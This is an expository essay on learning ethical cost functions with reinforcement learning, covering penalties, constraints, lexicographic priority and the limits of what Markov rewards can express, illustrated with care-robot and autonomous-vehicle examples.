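# Learning ethical cost functions by reinforcement learning from physical interaction

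## Background: reinforcement learning, ethical rules and the argument to be tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Designers supply a numerical reward for each step instead of telling the agent what to do, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total. Machine ethics, the study of how autonomous systems can behave ethically, increasingly uses reinforcement learning. The method is attractive because, if a designer can express an ethical rule in the rewards, the agent may learn to follow it in situations for which no one wrote instructions.

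Machine ethics overlaps with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In their June 2025 position paper *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, Vishwanath and Slavkovik trace the difference between the two fields to where each gets its standards. Machine ethicists mostly start from moral philosophy, while alignment researchers tend to collect human preferences and look for consensus. They judge that neither field is close to securing ethical behaviour from AI agents.

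### A robot hands over a cup

Suppose a care robot has to hand a cup of tea to a frail woman in an armchair. It works under one ethical rule: do not hurt or frighten her. The robot measures its approach speed, its distance from her and the force of any contact, all of which are relevant to the rule. Measured quantities like these, from which a designer can compute a cost, are called features. The robot must follow the rule at every handover, not just on average, so the robot's makers want a rule-bound agent, one that always keeps the rule, however much reward it gives up by doing so.

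The usual mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, which Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, use as the starting point for an ethical learner. It has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, each a snapshot of the situation (where the arm is, how fast it moves, who holds the cup);
- a set of actions $A$, such as advance, slow down, stop or let go;
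- transition probabilities $T(s,a,s') = \Pr(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, which gives a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

The transitions cover the mechanics of the arm and the woman's behaviour, such as reaching out or flinching. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. This assumption fails if she is still shaken from a clumsy handover an hour ago and the state does not include this.

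A policy is the mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. Where the agent observes the whole state, the formula is simply

$$\pi : S \to A$$

though a policy may also give probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of all rewards along the way, each shrunk by the discount:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)$$

The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 when the woman receives the cup and 0 at every other step, with $\gamma = 0.95$. A brisk approach that delivers the cup at step 5 has a return of about 0.77, and a gentle one that delivers it at step 10 has a return of about 0.60. The robot will learn to hurry if this is its only reward, because the return does not include the woman's comfort.

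The designer has to include effects on her in the sum. An evaluation function assigns the numbers or verdicts during training, and can be a formula, a learned model or a human judge. An ethical cost function is an evaluation function meant to score how far behaviour breaks an ethical rule. For the cup, to use illustrative figures, a designer might set a cost of 1 for any step in which the gripper presses on her with more than 10 newtons, or moves faster than half a metre per second within a metre of her, and a cost of 0 for every other step. This function is crisp, meaning every possible movement gets one definite verdict, computable from what the robot records. The designer can then subtract the cost from the reward as a penalty, set a limit on it, or give avoiding it priority over the task.

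### Learning the behaviour and learning the cost

Discussions of ethical learning often confuse two questions. One is whether a robot can learn to behave well as measured by a given ethical cost function. The other is whether a person or an algorithm can learn the cost function itself. It is possible to succeed at one kind of learning and fail completely at the other. With the formula above, the robot might practise until its cost was zero at every handover and still terrify the woman by approaching her silently from behind. Or it might learn very well what frightens her but have an arm too clumsy to act on that knowledge.

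This distinction is independent of the more familiar one between top-down and bottom-up methods. In *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) place methods on a scale from top-down, where people write explicit rules, to bottom-up, where an algorithm infers preferences from what people do. Written rules are easy to oversee but hard to define, and they may contradict one another. Inferred preferences adapt better to new situations, but they need a lot of data, which an adversary can poison, and they can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on an imperfect reward while missing its purpose. Tennant and colleagues favour hybrids, in which people state a moral principle and the agent learns by experience how to act on it. Hybrids are a sensible answer to the question about behaviour, but they leave the question about cost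 largely unanswered, because in the paper's main examples people still turn the principle into a reward or a constraint before learning starts.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis by Dargasz (2025), describes an architecture that keeps the two jobs separate. A simulated robot carries a package across a narrow bridge, where it may knock people into the river and where people sometimes fall in on their own. If it ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it afterwards that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds that reason to its store. Separate components then make the robot's behaviour conform to the obligations it has derived. The prototype did learn its duties from this feedback, but the judge in the experiments was a rule-based program, so every situation had a definite right answer before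 the robot learned anything. The tests therefore address whether an agent can learn a clear-cut standard from corrections, but leave open what happens when the judge is a person who hesitates.

Learning the cost can be split into two tasks. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates the grounding of a value, which measures how well behaviour accords with it, from a person's value system, which is the weight that person gives to each value. In the cup example, the grounding would measure how frightening a given approach is, and the weights would determine how much fright is acceptable in exchange for prompt tea. A rule-bound agent still needs the grounding, though it has no use for that kind of weight.

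Three techniques need defining here, two for learning a cost and one for acting on it.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward or cost function from observed behaviour, usually by assuming that the person observed was acting roughly optimally under that function. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the problem is ill-posed because several reward functions can lead to the same optimal policy.

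In *learning from comparisons*, a person chooses between pairs of short recordings of behaviour, and the algorithm fits a reward function that scores the chosen recordings higher than the rejected ones. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) uses this set-up.

A *constrained Markov decision process*, which *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) credits to Altman's work of 1999, adds a cost function to the ordinary process, so that reward measures how well the agent does its task and cost measures safety. In the notation of *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), the agent looks for the policy that solves

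$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ the expected discounted sum of costs and $d$ the limit.

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that a constraint on expected cost gives only a statistical guarantee, because it limits the average over many episodes and does not prohibit any single violation. This matters for a rule-bound agent. With a limit of 0.01 and the illustrative cost above, a robot can hurt someone by pressing too hard for one step in every hundred handovers and still satisfy the constraint.

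### The size of the field

Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, give the best available count of research on the subject. They searched seven databases for work that mentions reinforcement learning together with a term such as "machine ethics", "robot ethics" or "value alignment". In 2024 they reported 605 papers found and 62 analysed in the July version, and 808 found and 71 analysed in the revised version. Publications rose steadily from 2020 to a peak in 2023.

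This literature is small and tends to address the question about behaviour. In the review, 22 papers changed the agent's reward function to produce ethical conduct, far more than changed any other component. Seven used inverse reinforcement learning or a variant. Many papers did not state which ethical theory they followed or who had decided what counted as right.

The test worlds are mostly simple, and several are grids with forbidden squares. Two papers trained an agent to play a "vegan" Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts is unethical, and one team used a game in which agents must put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at each other. Violations in these worlds are exactly defined, since Pac-Man either eats a ghost or does not. Good results there are evidence that agents can learn to respect a definite prohibition, but only weak evidence that they can learn rules that depend on less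 definite words like "frighten". Research teams also rarely shared a test world and generally compared their ethical agents with agents that had no ethics, so there is little basis for ranking the methods.

### The argument in numbered premises

The obstacles to training the care robot can be stated as a single argument, which uses two technical terms. Convergence means that continued training brings a policy or an estimate to a fixed limit. Verification means showing, by proof or by exhaustive or statistical checking, that a system meets a stated specification.

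1. To train a robot to keep an ethical rule, someone must supply an evaluation function that encodes the rule.
2. Ethical rules contain vague terms, which have borderline cases that no further measurement settles.
3. The robot's model omits factors that matter to the right verdict.
4. Human feedback does not fully repair either fault.
5. Guarantees of convergence and verification hold only relative to the evaluation function used.

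The conclusion is that people can show, at best, that a learned agent follows a stand-in for the rule, not that it follows the rule itself.

The conclusion is about what anyone can show, so a robot might still never hurt or frighten the woman, and a stand-in might be so close to the rule that the difference seldom matters. Either fault is enough for the argument. If "frighten" had no borderline cases, the cost function would still differ from the rule because of the missing factors, and a robot with perfect sensors would still have to apply a vague word.

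Premise 1 still applies when a robot learns a policy by copying people, without a reward function, because somebody has to decide whose handovers are good enough to copy, and in doing so judges behaviour under the rule. When they introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, Ng and Russell granted that a policy can be learned by copying. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they argued for inferring a reward partly because a reward often describes behaviour far more compactly than the policy does. Dargasz raises a different worry, that scoring the outcomes of actions brings in a consequentialist view of ethics, on which only results count. This is an objection to evaluation functions that score outcomes, and the moral judge in the bridge world is a different kind.

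The standard example for premise 2 is "harm". Tennant and colleagues discuss Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being, and observe that harm still cannot be defined for robots in general because the word means such different things in different settings. Variation between settings is a different problem from vagueness, and a long enough list of settings might solve it, but no list would settle whether a woman who blinked and drew back her hand an inch was frightened. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that rule-based methods are brittle under this kind of ambiguity and that combining everything into a single reward hides the trade-offs. They propose training agents towards virtues, meaning stable dispositions, instead. This replaces the vague word "frighten" with one like "gentle", which seems no easier to score.

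The argument for premise 3 is close to a proof. Two handovers can have identical speed, distance and force at every step, even though the woman is watching the robot during one and is dozing during the other, then wakes startled to find a metal hand in front of her. Any cost computed from only those three features must be the same for both handovers, so it is wrong about at least one of them. Her attention is an unmodelled factor, meaning something that matters to the right verdict but is absent from the robot's state, features or simulator. An engineer can add a camera that tracks her eyes, but the same question then arises about her hearing, the heat of the tea and the bruise on her wrist. The premise requires only that nobody can know that the list of such factors is complete, not that the list is endless.

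Premise 4 is the most open to dispute, since asking people is the obvious remedy. Abel and colleagues show that asking can work well. They treat the "true" ethical utility function as a hidden part of the world that the agent can learn about only through observation. In one of their test cases, Cake or Death, taken from Armstrong, the agent considers two theories equally likely, that baking a cake is right (worth 1) and that killing three people is right (worth 3). If it acts at once, it expects 0.5 from baking and 1.5 from killing. If it first asks a person which theory is true and acts on the answer, it expects 2, less a small discount for the delay, so it asks. Because the hidden function never changes, the agent gains nothing by avoiding the answer.

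That reasoning assumes that a true function exists and that a person knows it. If someone asks the woman whether the last approach frightened her, she may say "a little, I suppose", and there may be no exact number behind the reply for the robot to discover. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the features inevitably miss things the expert cared about. The same work also reports the most encouraging result for the other side, a 2022 proof that demonstrations from several environments can yield a reward that carries over to new ones, even if the data do not determine the reward completely. The proof requires the transition probabilities of the environments to differ enough (in technical terms, their transition matrices must be linearly independent). This is real progress on ambiguity between rewards,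 but it does not help with a factor that the states leave out, such as whether she was awake.

A typical guarantee from learning theory illustrates premise 5. Write $V^{*}(s)$ for the expected return of the best policy from state $s$. For some algorithms there is a proof that, with high probability and after a manageable number of interactions, the agent's estimate $\hat V$ satisfies

$$|\hat V(s) - V^{*}(s)| \le \varepsilon$$

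for every state, where $\varepsilon$ is a small margin chosen in advance. The reward function $R$ sits inside the definition of $V^{*}$. If an engineer swaps a good ethical cost for a foolish one, the theorem remains true word for word, and the robot now approaches the best policy for the foolish cost. One could try to get round this by ignoring the formula, watching a thousand real handovers and asking the woman and her nurse after each whether the robot kept the rule. That would be a far better test than checking the robot against its own cost function. It would still be a test against the verdicts of two people on a thousand occasions, and on the borderline ones they may well disagree.

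## Writing a rule as a cost, a constraint or a priority

Even if every word in an ethical rule is perfectly clear and the robot's sensors record everything the rule mentions, somebody still has to turn the rule into an evaluation function before the robot can learn from it (Premise 1). A designer can penalize violations, forbid them outright, or rank avoiding them above every other aim. These choices lead to different behaviour, and there are clear rules that no reward for single steps can express.

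### Costs and constraints in a self-driving car

In optimal control, engineers compute the steering, braking or thrust that best achieves a stated goal, and they can write a rule as either a cost or a constraint. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) liken cost functions to consequentialism, because both weigh good and bad effects against each other, and constraints to the duties of deontological ethics, because both rule out some actions whatever the benefit.

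Their basic example is a car that has to follow a path without jerking the wheel. The controller looks ahead at $N$ moments, predicts the car's distance from the path $e(i)$ and its steering angle $\delta(i)$ at each, and picks the steering commands that minimise

$$J = C_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2 \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} \left|\delta(j+1) - \delta(j)\right|$$

The $C_1$ term penalises straying from the path and the $C_2$ term penalises sudden steering. The weights $C_1$ and $C_2$ set the trade-off between the two. If an engineer raises $C_2$, the car steers more gently but drifts further from the path. Lowering it has the opposite effect. She could also add a term that penalises hitting a pedestrian.

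A cost function that measures harm accurately can still have bad effects. Gerdes and Thornton cite Goodall's example of a car that chooses to hit a motorcyclist with a helmet instead of one without, because the first is more likely to survive. Each such choice reduces the expected injury in that accident. But if cars systematically choose this way, wearing a helmet makes a motorcyclist more likely to be hit, and fewer people will wear one. The cost function could also include the effect on helmet use, but the designer would then have to forecast how society will respond to every pattern in the car's choices. A constraint against selecting victims by their protective gear avoids the need for that forecast.

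Gerdes and Thornton prefer to treat collision avoidance as a constraint, so that the car considers only paths that avoid other road users and, if any exist, takes one however abruptly it must steer. The alternative is to keep a single cost function and weight a collision a million times more heavily than a turn of the wheel. They warn that when one cost is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, the problem may become poorly conditioned, meaning that tiny changes in the inputs cause large changes in the solution. The controller may then issue rapidly changing commands or take extreme actions. They compare this with Pascal's wager, where the penalty for wrongly disbelieving in God is so great that it outweighs every other consideration.

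Constraints have drawbacks too. In one of Gerdes and Thornton's simulations, an obstacle blocks the car's lane on a two-lane road. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car brakes and stays there, becoming an obstacle itself. If crossing a boundary has a finite cost instead, the car can pass on the left where the road allows, or use the shoulder. Gerdes and Thornton therefore suggest constraints for avoiding collisions and costs for traffic law, which human drivers also weigh against other aims. When no path satisfies every constraint, their controller replaces the constraints with very high costs, so even a duty can then be traded off.

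### How large a penalty has to be

The arithmetic of penalties is easiest to see in a small example. A robot delivers medicine in a care home. On the short route it has a probability of 0.01 of breaking its rule, which is never to bump into a resident. A detour never breaks the rule but costs 2 units of reward in lost time. If each violation carries a penalty $P$, the short route has an expected cost of $0.01P$, and the robot prefers the detour when

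$$0.01P > 2, \quad \text{that is, when } P > 200$$

With a penalty of 150, the robot takes the short route and bumps into someone about once in a hundred trips. The short route is the optimal policy for that penalty, so the collisions are not a failure of learning. With a penalty of 201, the robot always takes the detour, as it does with a penalty of 10,000. If a perfectly safe route exists, any large enough penalty will make the robot choose a safe route.

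The threshold depends on the building, not on how wrong it is to bump into people. If construction raises the cost of the detour to 5, the threshold rises to 500. A robot that keeps learning with a penalty of 201 will then return to the short route, even though nobody has changed the rule.

Suppose that the detour also has a violation probability of 0.001. The threshold hardly moves, since the robot prefers the detour once $0.009P > 2$, or $P > 222$. But if a cautious designer sets the penalty at 1,000,000, cutting the risk by one in ten thousand is worth 100 units, fifty times the cost of the detour, so the robot will slow down, wait and take long routes for tiny gains in safety. If staying in its dock carries no risk, it will stay there unless delivering the medicine is worth more than about 1,000 units. If a resident could walk into the robot even in its dock, tiny differences in risk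 will decide almost everything it does, and the value of delivering the medicine will have little effect.

Learning makes this worse because the robot has to estimate the risks from experience. At a penalty of 1,000,000, an error of 0.000002 in an estimated risk shifts the expected cost by 2 units, as much as the whole detour. Measuring a risk of 0.001 to that precision takes about 250 million trips. Until then, the robot's preference between two similar routes mostly reflects chance variation in its sample. This is a statistical problem related to the poor conditioning that worries Gerdes and Thornton.

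A constraint on expected cost leads to different behavior. If the limit is 0.005 violations per trip in the original building, where the detour causes no violations, the best policy is to choose between the short route and the detour at random with equal probability, which meets the limit exactly. A limit of zero forces the robot to take the detour, but no policy can meet that limit in the building where every route carries some risk.

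### Giving the rule priority

A third approach needs neither a price nor a limit. A dictionary orders words by their first letter and looks at the second only when the first letters are the same. Lexicographic priority applies the same idea to policies: the robot compares them on the rule, and lets the task decide only between policies that tie. With $J_C$ for the expected cost of violations and $J_R$ for the expected return on the task, policy $\pi$ beats policy $\pi'$ if

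$$J_C(\pi) < J_C(\pi'), \quad \text{or} \quad J_C(\pi) = J_C(\pi') \text{ and } J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi')$$

The medicine robot then takes a perfectly safe detour whether it costs 2 units or 5,000. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed learning algorithms for this ordering in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, and give Asimov's laws of robotics as a task that calls for it. They point out that the designer does not need to know beforehand how much safety is attainable. If the lowest achievable risk is 0.001, the robot will aim for 0.001. A constraint of 0.0005 would be impossible to meet, and one of 0.005 would allow more risk than necessary.

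Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, explain what sort of preference requires this treatment. They start from expected utility theory, in which von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences between gambles can be represented by one number per outcome if they satisfy four axioms. Under one of these, continuity, if someone ranks A above B and B above C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Shakerinava and colleagues add an outcome $o^{\dagger}$ so bad that any chance of it is unacceptable. For all safe gambles $p$ and $q$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$,

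$$\varepsilon\, o^{\dagger} + (1-\varepsilon)\, p \prec q$$

where $\prec$ means "is worse than". No gamble that includes $o^{\dagger}$ can tie with a safe one, so continuity fails and a single number per outcome is not enough. Two numbers, compared lexicographically, are. A designer who really means "never, at any price" therefore has a preference that no finite penalty represents exactly.

Shakerinava and colleagues also report that optimal policies keep many desirable properties of ordinary single-reward problems when rules are written as priorities, but not when they are written as constraints. The coin-tossing robot shows the difference, because a finite problem with one reward always has an optimal policy that doesn't choose actions at random.

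If a robot can never bring its risk to zero, giving safety priority over the task has the same effect as an infinite penalty. The robot will accept any loss on the task to reduce its risk, even by one in a billion. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the ordering with a small diagram of states, some of which carry a 0.1 probability of disaster. From one state, the agent gives up a large reward because the other direction is safer. From another, where both directions are equally safe, it goes for the reward. Such exact ties almost never occur between risks that a robot has estimated from experience, so the task would hardly ever affect its choices.

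For this reason Skalse and colleagues include a tolerance $\tau$. Their method treats actions as equal if their estimated scores on the rule are within $\tau$ of the best, and chooses between them by the task. They prove that learning ends at a lexicographically optimal policy if, among other conditions, $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions in a state. In general nobody can know that gap in advance. For larger tolerances they prove a weaker result, that the final shortfall on the top priority is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20\tau$ when the discount factor is 0.95. The tolerance thus allows a little of the trading that priority was meant to exclude, up to this bound. The guarantees cover only the final policy and don't limit violations during learning. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan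 and Prabhu (2024) describe the few earlier approaches they discuss as heuristics without theoretical guarantees, and note that these can fail to reach the goal.

### Computing a weight that is large enough

Ordinary learning algorithms expect one reward, so it helps to know exactly how large a penalty has to be. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) compute this with a method they call ethical embedding.

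People first supply a moral value in two parts: a list of norms that prohibit or oblige certain actions, and a score between −1 and 1 for how praiseworthy an action is. The method turns these into rewards. Each violation of a norm earns −1, which gives a normative reward $R_N$, and each praiseworthy action earns its score, which gives an evaluative reward $R_E$. With $R_0$ as the reward for the task, the method looks for the smallest weight $w$ above which every policy that is optimal for

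$$R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E)$$

is also ethical. An ethical policy here never violates a norm and collects as much praise as possible. The agent should then do as well on the task as it can within those bounds.

The test case is a small grid world in which rubbish blocks an agent's way to its destination. The agent can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but may hit a second agent, or take it to a bin, which is slow. It gets 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for each step that doesn't reach it. It also loses 1 for hitting the other agent and gains 1 for using the bin.

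The computation begins by finding every policy that is optimal for at least one weight. In this world there are three.

| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Optimal when $w$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the ethical rewards | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Obeys the norm against hitting | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The method then takes the two policies with the highest ethical value and finds the weight at which their totals are equal:

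$$0.59 + 0.24w = 1.43 + 0.12w, \quad \text{so } w = \frac{0.84}{0.12} = 7$$

Any weight above 7 is enough. With a weight of 7.1, an agent using the standard algorithm Q-learning settled on the bin in fewer than 1,500 episodes. An agent that only had to follow the prohibition would need a weight above 5.2, which is enough to stop it from hitting anyone. The additional 1.8 is needed to make the agent perform the praiseworthy act as well.

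In an earlier version of the work, *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar set the ethical rewards at 10 and −10 in the same game, and the minimal weight falls to 0.7. So the weight alone does not measure how much priority the agent gives to ethics. They also prove that a sufficient weight always exists in a finite world where ethical behaviour is possible. Such a world has finitely many deterministic policies. Each unethical policy scores lower than an ethical one once the weight reaches some threshold, so the largest threshold is high enough for all of them.

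The method assumes that people have already written the norms and scored the actions, and the earlier paper states that it takes the reward specification as given. The norms must not contradict each other. The world must be finite, and the designer must know its transition probabilities to compute the candidate policies. At least one ethical policy must exist, which in the 2022 version means a policy that never violates a norm. This excludes the care home in which every route carries some risk. A sceptic might object that the ethical policy is itself one of the candidates, so a designer who can compute the weight could install that policy without any learning. This seems right for a grid world, where the Q-learning run mainly confirms the designer's calculation.

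A finite weight can succeed here even though no finite penalty can represent an absolute prohibition. The weight only has to make one policy optimal, while representing the prohibition means reproducing a complete ranking of policies from best to worst, which is much harder. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. They also prove that a single reward can reproduce a complete ranking only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of the objectives, which rules out priorities and constraints except in degenerate cases.

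They care about the ranking because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to order the imperfect ones correctly. Suppose the medicine robot faces a penalty of 201 and the detour is perfectly safe. The efficient detour scores −2, the short route −2.01, and a clumsy detour that wastes another 5 units −7. A ranking that puts the rule first would place the clumsy detour second, but the reward places it last. A half-trained robot that has found only the clumsy detour could raise its score by switching to the short route and breaking the rule. Raising the penalty to 800 reverses that comparison, but a robot that usually takes the efficient detour and takes the short route once in a thousand trips would score about −2.006, which still beats the clumsy detour. Under any finite penalty, a policy that breaks the rule rarely enough can outscore a less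 efficient one that never breaks it.

### Clear rules that no reward for single steps can express

The rules so far concern single events, such as a bump or a throw. Other clear rules concern a pattern of behaviour, and sometimes no reward can express them. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied rewards that depend only on the present step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state). In their setup, a designer can describe a task as a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses that task if all the acceptable policies are optimal and every other policy scores strictly less. They proved that for some environments and some sets of acceptable policies, no such reward exists.

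Their main example has the form of an "exclusive or". In one version, a robot alternates between rooms 0 and 1, starting in room 0. In each room it can take action $a$ or action $b$, and both lead to the other room. There are four deterministic policies, $aa$, $ab$, $ba$ and $bb$, where the first letter is the action in room 0 and the second is the action in room 1. The task is to use each action in exactly one room, so only $ab$ and $ba$ are acceptable.

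Because the robot's actions do not affect where it goes, the discounted number of visits to each room is the same under every policy. Call these numbers $n_0$ and $n_1$, and write $r_0(a)$ for the reward for action $a$ in room 0, and so on. Then

$$V_{ab} = n_0 r_0(a) + n_1 r_1(b), \qquad V_{ba} = n_0 r_0(b) + n_1 r_1(a)$$

$$V_{aa} = n_0 r_0(a) + n_1 r_1(a), \qquad V_{bb} = n_0 r_0(b) + n_1 r_1(b)$$

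Adding up each line gives the same four terms, so

$$V_{ab} + V_{ba} = V_{aa} + V_{bb}$$

If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. But the two sides are equal, so no choice of rewards can produce this ranking. This holds even if the acceptable policies have different scores, because the argument does not require their scores to be equal.

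Swapping the acceptable and unacceptable policies makes the example less contrived. Suppose that a different resident lives in each room, that $a$ means using first names and $b$ means using surnames, and that the rule is to treat both residents alike. Now $aa$ and $bb$ are acceptable, $ab$ and $ba$ are not, and the same equation rules out every reward, even though the rule is precise and easy to check. Abel and colleagues give a similar case, in which a robot on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one.

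Abel and colleagues also tested how often no reward can express a given set of acceptable policies. They drew 200 random sets at a time in tiny worlds, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Ethical rules are not random sets, so these experiments do not measure how often a real rule would fail. To check a particular rule, a designer can use the paper's efficient algorithm, which either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a complete model of a finite environment. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments separately while no single reward expresses it in both, so a reward that suits one building may fail in the next.

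### The price of memory and of extra rewards

The natural reply is to give the robot memory by including in its state the form of address it used in the last room. A designer can then give a reward of 1 whenever the robot repeats that form, and the only optimal policies are those that treat both residents alike. The reward again depends only on the present state and action, because the state now records the earlier form of address.

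A reward machine keeps track of the past events that a reward depends on. *RM-VLM* (2026) defines it as a finite set of memory states, rules for moving between them when certain events occur, and a reward for each move. In an example from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), an agent must visit a coffee machine and then an office. Whether it should be rewarded on reaching the office depends on whether it has already been to the coffee machine, so the reward machine records that visit. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a reward machine as keeping just enough memory that the reward depends only on the current states of the environment and the reward machine, which allows standard algorithms to work.

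Adding memory makes the learning problem larger, because the learner now faces every combination of a physical state and a memory state. *DeepDFA* (2026) uses this product as its enlarged state space. The two rooms and three memory states (nothing yet, first name, surname) make only six combinations. But a robot that may not visit any of ten residents a second time before it has visited all the others has to remember who has had a visit, which takes up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ memory states. With 10,000 physical states, that makes about ten million combinations. Abel and colleagues warn that if a designer does not know what to remember and lets the reward depend on the entire history, the difficulty grows so fast with the length of the history that such rewards may not be a reasonable target for learning.

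An algorithm can also learn the machine from examples, but this takes more computation. In *FORM* (2025), the number of candidate transition rules grows with the number of memory states $|U|$ as $(|U|-2)(|U|-1)k$, where $k$ limits the number of alternatives in each rule. Increasing the memory states from 5 to 20 raises the number of candidate rules from $12k$ to $342k$.

Another reply is to keep the state small and use more than one reward. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves the "exclusive or" case with two rewards and a lower limit on each. Action $a$ earns 0 on both, and action $b$ earns 1 on one and −1 on the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limits require the discounted count of $b$ actions to lie between 2 and 8. This rules out $aa$, with a count of 0, and $bb$, with 10, but allows $ab$ and $ba$, which have counts of about 4.7 and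 5.3 in the alternating rooms. Miura proves that some set of rewards and limits can separate any acceptable deterministic policies from unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy produces the same pattern of visits and actions as an unacceptable one.

This extends what rewards can express, but it has two weaknesses. The proof allows as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, and a world with ten states and four actions has more than a million policies. It also covers only deterministic policies. A robot that tosses a coin at the start of each episode and then follows either $aa$ or $bb$ throughout has an average count of 5, so it satisfies both limits even though it breaks the rule in every episode.

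Later work has established exactly which preferences a single reward can represent. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reports a 2023 theorem by Bowling and colleagues that a Markov reward can represent a preference between policies if and only if the preference satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. In its simplest form, the fifth axiom requires that delaying two possible futures by one step multiplies the difference in value between them by $\gamma$, whatever happens in that step. Of the failures above, a prohibition that no reward can outweigh violates continuity, one of the four axioms. Miura suggests that sets of acceptable policies like the "exclusive or" violate another, independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option does not change which of them is better.

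None of this refutes premise 1, since a priority ordering, a set of limits or a reward machine is still an evaluation function that somebody has to supply. But supplying one can require a model of the environment as well as an understanding of the rule. This is true of Skalse and Abate's "modal" tasks, which concern what is possible as well as what happens, such as a task in which an agent must always be able to return to its starting point. Similarly, a care home might require that a resident always be able to reach her alarm cord, even if she never pulls it. Skalse and Abate prove that for any one known environment some ordinary reward fits such a task, but that, except in trivial cases, no single reward fits it in all environments. The designer therefore has to work out every situation in which the robot would block the resident's way to the cord, and do so again whenever somebody moves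 the bed.

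## Rules that conflict or have exceptions

A robot in a care home may have to keep its distance from residents, deliver medicine on time and stay out of bedrooms at night. Even if each rule is clear, the robot may sometimes be unable to follow them all. Rules also have exceptions, and some rules apply only after the robot has broken another.

### When no action satisfies every rule

In optimal control, a dilemma has an exact meaning. Let $u$ be the robot's planned movements, $J(u)$ the cost of the plan for the task, and $g_k(u) \le 0$ the condition that the plan keeps rule $k$. The controller solves

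$$\min_u J(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_k(u) \le 0 \text{ for every } k$$

Gerdes and Thornton define a dilemma as a case in which this problem is infeasible, meaning that no plan meets every constraint. Adding a rule can shrink the set of permitted plans but never enlarge it, so having more rules makes dilemmas more likely. Most dilemmas are ordinary situations, such as when a car can avoid another vehicle only by crossing a double yellow line.

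Their controller then falls back on high costs, as noted earlier. It does this with a slack variable $s_k$, the amount by which the plan may overstep rule $k$, at a high price $\rho_k$:

$$\min_{u,\,s} J(u) + \sum_k \rho_k s_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_k(u) \le s_k, \; s_k \ge 0$$

If the penalty weights are high enough, the slack variables normally stay at zero whenever some plan satisfies every rule. When no plan does, the weights determine which rule the chosen plan breaks.

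Suppose that the medicine robot must stay at least 1 metre from every resident. In a narrow corridor, Ada and Ben walk up to it from opposite ends until they are 1.6 metres apart. If the robot (treated as a point) stands $x$ metres from Ada, the rule requires $x \ge 1$ for Ada and $x \le 0.6$ for Ben. Anywhere between those two positions, the total shortfall is 0.4 metres. If the penalty per metre of shortfall is the same for both residents, all these positions are equally good. If Ada's penalty is 1% higher, she gets her full metre and Ben bears the whole shortfall. If the designer squares the shortfalls before adding them up, the robot stands almost exactly midway, even with that 1% difference. The rule doesn't specify how to share the harm, so the choice between plain and squared shortfalls does, and an engineer may well make that choice for numerical convenience.

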